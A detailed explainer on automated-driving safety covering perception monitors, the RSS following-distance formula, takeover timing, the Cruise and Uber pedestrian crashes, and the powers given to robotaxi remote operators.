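Such situations can arise well inside the ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that an AI system has only an approximate model of its ODD, which leaves parts of the ODD inadequately covered. The street, weather and time of day may all be within limits while the camera records an object unlike any in the training data. A neural network will usually still give that object a familiar label, sometimes with a high confidence score.

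### Monitors that check perception

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tested two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a German car park. The first compared the objects detected by two AI models, one using a camera and the other lidar. It compared only objects in a zone around the car, because comparing everything in view would have raised needless alarms about distant objects. The zone's size depended on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance.

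The team stuck a poster of a car on a box and placed it in the ID.3's path. The camera model labelled it a truck, but the lidar model did not classify it as a vehicle. Once the box was inside the zone, the monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two models, a disagreement reveals an error but not which model made it. The full design would use three or more models and take a vote. If every model misses the same object, the monitor cannot detect the error because the models agree.

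The second monitor looked for camera images unlike the training data. One technique for this is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A network trained on ordinary street scenes tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests something new. When an actor lay down in the road, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. The team then retrained the perception model on the recording. In a repeat of the scene, the model recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm.

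These demonstrations did not measure rates of missed hazards or false alarms. The repeat also closely resembled the recording used for retraining, so it gives little evidence of how the system would respond to people lying in other places or positions. The design includes a backup that finds objects with fixed geometric rules instead of AI, but Aslam and colleagues have not yet validated the switch to it.

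### Why copies of one design can fail together

If two perception channels each miss a hazard once in 10,000 encounters and their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 100 million encounters (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴). But if 5% of the misses have a cause that affects both channels, such as low sun or an error in shared training data, both miss it about once in 200,000 encounters (0.05 × 10⁻⁴), which is 500 times as often. A third channel with the same weakness would barely lower that rate.

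Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Tesla's paired chips are vulnerable to it because both run the same network. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, cite a lesson from nuclear power that extra copies of a component cannot by themselves make failure extremely unlikely. Plants also need components of different designs, for example in their emergency diesel generators.

A car can get some of this diversity from sensors that work on different physical principles. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes faults from performance limits. Technical separation can often stop a hardware or software fault in one channel from affecting another. Using different sensor types reduces shared performance limits but cannot eliminate them. For example, heavy snow can degrade cameras and lidar at the same time.

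The safety monitors can also be a weak point. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modelled accidents at junctions. In some runs, the driving software was 100 to 1,000 times as likely to respond wrongly after a perception failure as after a correct detection. Even so, safety depended mainly on the failure rate of the driving software, including its safety monitors, because perception failures were rare in the model. The result would not carry over to a car whose perception often fails.

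### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known set of rules for checking driving decisions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can guarantee that others will not hit it, so RSS aims for a car that never causes a collision. It turns common-sense principles, such as not hitting the car ahead and taking care where the view is limited, into formulas that software can check.

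For following distance, RSS assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as one can reasonably expect. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes only gently. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

where v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car ahead, ρ the response time, a the strongest acceleration during that time, b the gentlest braking by the car behind, and B the hardest braking by the car ahead. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

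Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The car behind covers 10.25 metres before it responds, reaching 21 metres per second, and then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. With a response time of 1 second, it is 21 + 60.5 − 25, or about 56 metres. The extra half second adds 16 metres because the car behind travels further before braking and brakes from a higher speed.

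A monitor can recalculate this distance every cycle. If the actual gap is too small, the car must brake at rate b or harder once its response time has passed, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way cannot hit the car ahead, as long as the assumptions hold. RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. As *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains, a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too small, so a car alongside in the next lane does not by itself trigger braking.

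The result depends heavily on the chosen values. If the car behind is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² or more, instead of 4, the 40-metre gap shrinks to 22 metres. The car might brake that hard on a dry road but not on a wet one. Assuming that the car ahead can stop instantly would instead stretch the 40-metre gap to 65 metres, which is hard to keep in normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the values, because they determine what a driver may assume about others.

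The formula also assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct. If perception measures the car ahead at 20 metres per second when it is doing 15, the true safe gap is 51 metres, and the monitor approves one that is 11 metres too short. If perception misses the car, the monitor has no gap to check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and propose at least two independent subsystems to detect every object. The proof about following distance therefore relies on perception channels that do not fail together.

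*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists further uncertainties, including worn brakes, slopes, bends and slippery surfaces. It also shows that the original formula can miss a collision because it compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² behind a truck travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s². Even with no response delay, the car gains 10 metres on the truck before their speeds match. But the car would stop in 56 metres and the truck in 67, so the original formula requires no gap between them. The paper adds a term for such cases.

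### Continue, pull over or stop in lane

Once the system has diagnosed a problem, it has to choose a response. In some vehicles, a person on board can take over. Otherwise, the ADS can keep driving with limits or bring the car to a minimal risk condition by stopping at the roadside or in its lane.

| Response | What must still work | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits | Enough sensing, computing and braking for the reduced speed or area | Another fault while the car is in traffic |
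| Pull over | Steering, a view to the side and rear, and a free place to stop | Hitting someone on the way, or stopping in a bad place |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, and ideally a view to the rear | A collision from behind, or blocked traffic |

Continuing makes sense if the car can determine what it can still do safely. For example, a fault might cut the distance at which the car reliably detects a stationary object from 100 to 40 metres. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the car could stop in time from about 95 km/h before the fault but only from about 58 km/h after it. It could finish its trip on slower streets but should leave a fast road. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the ODD into small parts, each with its own driving limits. This approach can also cover faults, but the car must be able to identify which part applies.

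Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but it is the hardest option for a system already in trouble, which may have to cross a lane, judge whether a space is free and watch for cyclists.

Stopping in lane requires much less of the system, but the drivers behind have to react. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that braking in a straight line without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection and braked this way on a city street with another car behind. They judged the strategy unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

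The risk of stopping also depends on the road. Kröger and Brettin consider a stop in a motorway lane usually unsafe, because other vehicles approach so fast. A motorway shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop. An in-lane stop is less dangerous in a city, where speeds are lower and drivers are more used to stationary cars, though the car should still clear the lane if it can.

### Stops that create new hazards

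*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles whose stops caused problems. Some blocked buses, trams or emergency vehicles. During severe weather in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution but partly obstructed traffic, including at a ramp. During a power cut, others stopped abruptly, and human drivers had to swerve around them. The reports come from news stories, hearings and city documents, and Tandon and colleagues call them a small sample, so they don't show how often such problems occur.

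Storms and power cuts can also stop many cars at once, which can close a street rather than just block a lane. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and could not clear the road. A safety case that assesses each stop separately would not account for this risk.

Incidents like this put pressure on companies to get stopped cars out of the way quickly. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, had already drawn heavy criticism for them when one of its cars did serious harm by moving again too soon.

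### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used reports by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct what happened next. Cruise had hired both firms, and parts of Exponent's report are redacted. Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report left out General Motors' internal discussions.

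After the robotaxi and the Nissan set off on a green light, a pedestrian stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane first. Its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car kept accelerating towards her, more than doubling its speed while she was in its lane. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her path. The robotaxi's forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not account for that possibility.

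| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h, in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
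| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her trapped underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which gradually slows the car |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

According to Exponent, the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It did brake before impact, but only because its software detected an unidentified obstacle and treated it as a possible person.

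The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian because its software misdiagnosed the collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact. The pedestrian was so close that the car's own body largely hid her from its lidar, and the software misjudged where the car had hit her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent also found the car had failed to detect where she was and was wrong about its own position. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

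Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over by then. The dragging ended because onboard software detected a slipping wheel, though it did not identify the cause. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have dragged the woman for up to 30 metres. The monitor limited the harm after perception had failed because it relied on the car's motion instead of its view of the street.

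Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car was carrying out a response its designers had programmed for a different kind of crash. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to automate the pull-over, and recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision. Before the car moves at all, the system should locate every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be underneath it.

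The woman survived with severe injuries. Cruise did not bring up the dragging when it met state and federal regulators the next day, although more than 100 of its staff already knew about it. On 24 October the California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise later acknowledged that the suspension was partly due to its failure to disclose the dragging. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

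In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and told regulators that the new version would have kept the car stationary after the collision. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians (NHTSA, 2025). The recall dealt only with behaviour after a crash, so it did not address the acceleration towards a person on a crosswalk or the late braking. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

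### When a stopped car may move again

The Cruise car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could check what it had hit. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after a human operator (on board or remote) or the vehicle's own checks have confirmed that the cause is gone. The ISO 23793-1 standard always requires human involvement before the vehicle resumes its trip.

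Neither addresses what should happen if the cause remains. For instance, a car may still be able to drive after losing its backup power supply. Kröger and Brettin describe three choices for the remote operator: leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it "limp" slowly to a safer place. On a motorway, a damaged car limping from its lane to the shoulder could swerve into faster traffic or lose its connection halfway. Leaving it in the lane exposes it to a collision from behind, so both options may carry an unacceptable risk.

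To see how such decisions unfold, the researchers listed nearly 30 reasons why a car might need to stop, from sensor faults and sudden ice to passengers who interfere. They worked through five of them as branching sequences of yes-or-no questions, in two workshops with up to eight participants. In most cases the car could reach a minimal risk condition, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for. The workshops produced plausible sequences but no estimates of their probability.

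The operator first faces the dilemma when it decides where its cars may drive. Kröger and Brettin propose restricting the ODD to places where a car can reach an acceptable stop, even if it could drive well elsewhere. This rule could exclude a motorway section without a shoulder, although the car has never had trouble driving there.

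## People inside the vehicle: supervising, taking over and test driving

If an automated car gets into trouble, a person in the driver's seat can take over instead of the car having to stop. How well this works depends largely on what that person was doing a few seconds earlier. The driver of a level 2 car should already be watching the road, while the driver of a level 3 car may be watching a film. A test driver is paid to watch the road because the system's makers expect it to make mistakes.

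| | Level 2 driver | Level 3 driver | Test driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must notice | Hazards on the road and errors by the system | The system's request, then the traffic | Hazards, errors by the system and odd behaviour to report |
| Time to act | Sometimes under a second | Usually at least 10 seconds under UN rules | Sometimes under a second |
| Controls | Steering wheel and pedals | Steering wheel and pedals | Steering wheel and pedals, often with a button that switches the system off |
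| Attention checks | Sensors in the steering wheel or a camera facing the driver | Seat, belt and driver sensors | Whatever the company sets up, such as cameras or a second crew member |

### Supervising a level 2 system

A level 2 driver cannot rely on the car to warn them in time when it makes a mistake. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations where their automated steering could not keep them in their lane. One car warned its driver an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in half a second. A driver who waited for the warning would almost certainly have reacted too late, but one watching the lane could have seen the car drifting.

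Carmakers check drivers' attention with sensors that detect a hand on the wheel, or with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. Neither method is conclusive, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone, or look at the road while thinking about something else. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes two earlier level 2 crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, whose probable causes included inattention and overreliance on the automation. After the Florida crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged.

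### A level 3 takeover, step by step

A level 3 car must give its driver early notice to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs this for cars that drive themselves on motorways and similar roads, where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical divider separates the two directions. The regulation originally capped the speed at 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. A car that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, not including the United States.

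The car has to check continuously that the driver could take over. It needs at least two signs of this from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. Without them, it warns the driver, and if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, it requests a takeover. It also requests a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

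Suppose the driver is watching a film on the car's screen when the system detects roadworks ahead that it cannot handle. The system must then issue what the regulation calls a transition demand.

| Time since the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, stops the film and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, with vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
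| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre: switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop |
| After stopping | Switches the system off, keeps the hazard lights on and stays put until someone drives it |

The driver can take over at any point in this sequence by holding the wheel while steering, braking or accelerating. During a takeover demand, the driver can also just grip the wheel, provided the car confirms that they are paying attention, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel slows the car but does not switch the system off. These rules make it harder to switch the system off by accident and leave nobody steering.

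If nobody responds to a takeover demand, the car should decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared, except very briefly or after a severe failure. From 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in the first ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking, so it stops about 520 metres from where it issued the demand. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before it gets there. It should choose the least risky stopping place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

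The system has to keep driving safely while it waits. If a collision becomes imminent, it must brake or swerve by itself. The main exception is a severe failure, after which the system may start the stopping manoeuvre at once and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements.

The availability check could also take 30 seconds to detect that a driver has fainted, if it happens just after a blink. The warning may then last 15 seconds, and the car may wait at least another 10 before it starts to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h travels about two kilometres with nobody able to take over.

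### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the standard baseline. It combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. Most of the experiments measured the time from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking or steering. The 520 mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

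Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a hands-free visual task added only 0.29 seconds. A sound or vibration cut takeover time by 1.41 seconds compared with a visual signal alone, though few studies tested this. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their position first, so a slower takeover can be better.

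These figures may be too optimistic for ordinary drivers. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Most tested the same people repeatedly, and participants were about a second faster the second time they took over. Two newer experiments have a similar weakness, because their drives were too short to show how someone responds after an uneventful hour. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants in a simulator at Delft University of Technology did a memory task while the car drove at 100 km/h towards a crash site. The request to take over came seven seconds before the car would reach the site, but only 30 to 60 seconds after the automated driving began. Trials in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* lasted three to five minutes.

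Many experiments also give drivers less time than the UN regulation normally does. Drivers in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* had four or eight seconds to merge into another lane at a construction site. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* allowed four or five seconds, and *Highly automated driving* allowed eight. These results are most relevant to sudden failures, when the system might not be able to keep driving for ten seconds. By contrast, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* let participants sleep in a seat reclined to 45 degrees. The car then raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds to take over.

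Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers who had little time to take over reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the traffic situation looked up and pressed the takeover switch sooner, but that the time until their first deliberate control input depended mainly on their spare mental capacity. A camera can therefore detect that a driver is looking at the road before the driver has worked out what to do.

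### Why the average is the wrong design figure

A car that allowed exactly the average takeover time would give many drivers too little time. Most people respond within a few seconds, but some take far longer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) warn in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, that averages hide these slow drivers.

One study in their review measured older drivers who had been reading, and found a mean of 4.33 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.84. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, the share of drivers who would respond too late is:

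| Time allowed | Share responding too late |
|---|---|
| 4.33 seconds (the mean) | 42% |
| 7 seconds | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% |

With the same mean but a standard deviation of 3 seconds, about 5% of responses would miss the ten-second limit, four times as many. If a fleet issued 100,000 requests a day, late responses would rise from about 1,200 to about 5,000. This calculation also leaves out the worst cases, because a curve fitted to alert volunteers cannot predict how many drivers will be asleep. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that their averages cannot show how much time is safe, because outliers determine the risk of a collision.

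Drivers also need time after their first input to steady the car and complete a manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues used ten studies that recommended a time allowance to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a further 6 seconds of margin. The total is a little below the UN regulation's ten seconds. But most of these studies recommended the longest time they tested, or a longer one, so testing a wider range of times might have produced a higher figure.

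Drivers may dismiss a very early takeover request as a false alarm, so giving everyone a minute would not solve the problem. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin. This would help a driver with a phone in hand. But the prediction could be wrong for the slowest drivers, who need it most, so the car still needs to be able to stop on its own.

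### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and one operator sat in the driver's seat as a backup. At 9:58 p.m., it was travelling at about 72 km/h on a lit road when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed in front of it where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the impact from the car's data and video.

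| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no path into the SUV's lane | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the SUV's lane and plans to steer around her | Is looking down |
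| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |

The SUV hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in time as she walked across the road, but each time the software changed her label, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. The software also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

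Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the wait began. If braking at up to 7 metres per second squared could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

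Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its emergency braking on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

All of this left the operator as the main protection. She had completed three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records show that the phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to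 four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Uber had good reason to expect such lapses. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, yet its managers rarely checked video from the cameras inside the cars. In autumn 2017 it also cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. A new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, but the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use it.

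The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber's part is especially important for a safety case because the company had used the operator to justify weaker automatic braking, but had little evidence that operators were watching the road.

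### Keeping test drivers alert

The case for a human backup in testing is still strong. An unfinished system will meet situations on public roads that its developers did not foresee, and an attentive person may recognise a hazard that every sensor channel has misread. Test drivers can also take over quickly. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, in which the average time was 1.14 seconds. But such records include only the times a driver took over, so they do not measure how often a driver failed to notice that a takeover was needed.

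The main objection is that people are bad at watching for rare failures. Researchers call this drop in attention automation complacency, and have found it in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. The NTSB points out that complacency increases as the automation improves, because the person has fewer failures to detect.

Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 hours and the test driver misses 2% of these mistakes. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 5,000 hours. Engineers later make the system ten times as reliable, but the driver, with less to do, now misses 10% of its mistakes. One then goes uncorrected every 10,000 hours, so the car and driver together are only twice as safe. If the driver missed 20%, there would be no improvement. A company therefore cannot assume that a test driver who was effective with last year's software is equally effective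 with this year's.

One of three common remedies Uber adopted after the crash was a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor. In Tempe, the operator looked up on her own one second before the impact. A chime three seconds into her last glance away would have sounded about three seconds before the impact. However, the camera cannot detect whether someone whose eyes are on the road is paying attention.

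Uber also returned to two-person crews. The second person records events so the driver does not have to, and also watches the road. Having a colleague in the next seat makes it harder for the driver to watch television unnoticed. But both people can become complacent while watching the same reliable system, so a company should not treat them as two independent safeguards.

The last remedy was shorter shifts. Uber had allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a break after at most four and a half hours. It cut the time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a mandatory break after two. This may reduce fatigue, but it would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired.

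The NTSB said the second operator and the attention monitoring only began to address the problem. Changes to the car reduced Uber's dependence on the operator more directly. Uber's software no longer held back emergency braking, and it kept an object's history when the object's label changed. Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on during tests. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 km/h.

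### Tesla's move away from onboard monitors

Tesla reduced the human role in its robotaxis in stages. When it began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat. This safety monitor could tell the car to stop but had no steering wheel or pedals, so could do little about a hazard that required swerving. Tesla later moved monitors into the driver's seat for trips on faster roads. In January 2026 it began offering some rides in Austin with no monitor on board. Elluswamy said these cars would start as a small part of a fleet that still mostly carried monitors. Tesla also removed the driving controls with the Cybercabs in September.

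Tesla would need to know how often monitors had intervened, what would have happened if they had not, and which hazards they had missed to justify each step. Its total of 10 million autonomous miles, which may include supervised driving, does not provide this information. A mile with a monitor tests the car and the person together. If the monitor prevented a crash, counting that mile as safe for the ADS would hide a failure that could cause a crash when no monitor is present.

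## People outside the vehicle: what remote staff may do and whose decision counts

When a driverless robotaxi gets stuck, the first people who can help usually see the street only through the car's cameras. Their powers differ between companies, and little about them was public until 2026. That February, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven companies. Aurora replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox sent their own letters. All seven claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). But three weeks before Markey sent his questions, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, which casts doubt on that claim.

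### Assistance, driving and stopping

Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the vehicle's software uses the remote worker's input. If the input goes into perception or planning, as with "the left lane is closed", the ADS still works out a trajectory and performs the driving task, so the person is assisting. If it goes straight to the controllers for the steering, motor and brakes, the person is driving. The equipment on the worker's desk does not determine which of these the person is doing. For example, a remote assistant could turn a steering wheel to indicate that the car should go around an object, and the software could treat the movement as information about the object.

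A remote stop is harder to classify. Some researchers use the term "remote intervention" when a person orders a safe stop, releases a stopped car or switches the ADS off, without steering. The ADS performs the driving task until the car stops if it chooses where and how to stop, but the person performs a small part of that task if their command applies the brakes directly.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman objects that a person who tells a car what colour a traffic light is is already doing some of the driving. Waymo had told a Senate hearing that such advice is "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also one computer input among many. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman imagines a shuttle on a fixed path whose only driving task is to stop or go at traffic lights. If a remote person makes that choice, it is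 hard to argue that the software is the driver.

Both views can be right, because the driving task includes recognising events as well as responding to them. The software moves the car, but a person has done part of the recognising. Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car might count as level 2 while it waits for help. That comparison is weaker, because a level 2 driver has to watch constantly and be ready to brake at once, and a Waymo assistant does neither. Yoshida points out in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that the law does not settle who was driving if bad advice leads to a crash. Whatever the label, a safety case has to show that the software and the person are safe together.

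### One request, step by step

An unusual pattern of cones ahead of the car could mean that one lane is closed or that both lanes shift to the side. Waymo's *Fleet response* uses a similar example to explain the company's process.

The car requests help when its software cannot settle on one interpretation of the situation. It slows or stops, and Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent with the right certification. According to Waymo's letter, the software may also send a request when it could proceed confidently, as an extra safeguard. But it can only request help with a problem it has detected, so if it confidently labels a person as a barrel, it sends no request. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns of cars that do not detect that they are outside their area of competence.

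The agent receives a question, such as which lane the cones close, along with live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can rewind the video. The 3D picture leaves out anything the software missed, so the agent has to look for those objects in the video.

Depending on the request, the agent can answer the question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request, and the agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Approving a plan is quicker than drawing one, but an agent who sees many good plans in a row may become complacent and approve a bad one, much as a test driver can stop watching a reliable car.

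The ADS keeps updating its view of the street while it waits. Waymo reports that its ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. When an answer arrives, the software checks it against current conditions. In one of Waymo's videos, the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. May Mobility's software can also reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. If the car still cannot continue, the company may have to send someone to collect it.

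The last step is to log the interaction. Waymo logs every interaction, and May Mobility also records its agents' screens. To investigate a wrong answer, a reviewer needs the exact question, the images the agent saw, the time of each step and the software's own estimate before the answer came. With only the questions and answers, the reviewer could not tell whether the agent was careless or the picture was blurred.

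The connection can also fail while remote staff are assisting a vehicle. Aurora states that its trucks do not depend on an answer from remote staff and would, for example, pull off the freeway if none came. That works where the ADS can drive unaided. Brettin and colleagues describe a harder case: a remote operator is guiding a car through a construction site outside its ODD when the connection drops halfway. The operator can no longer control the car, and the ADS may be unable to stop safely in those conditions. They propose allowing remote operation only where an onboard system can still reach a minimal risk condition without the connection.

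### What seven companies allow

The companies' letters describe different powers:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Direct control of the vehicle's movement |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice to driverless trucks | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes | None |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, or direct the vehicle to move or stop safely | None |
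| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions and propose lanes or paths | A 2 mph (3 km/h) nudge onto the shoulder, never used outside training as of February 2026 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, reboot systems and nudge the car forwards or backwards | Temporary control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |

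Tesla's staff can take control only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and only if the ADS grants access. The software also checks the connection and the car's condition. This is remote driving by Shi and colleagues' definition, even though Tesla limits it to rare cases. At 10 mph the car covers 4.5 metres a second, so a mistake or a frozen video feed could still injure someone.

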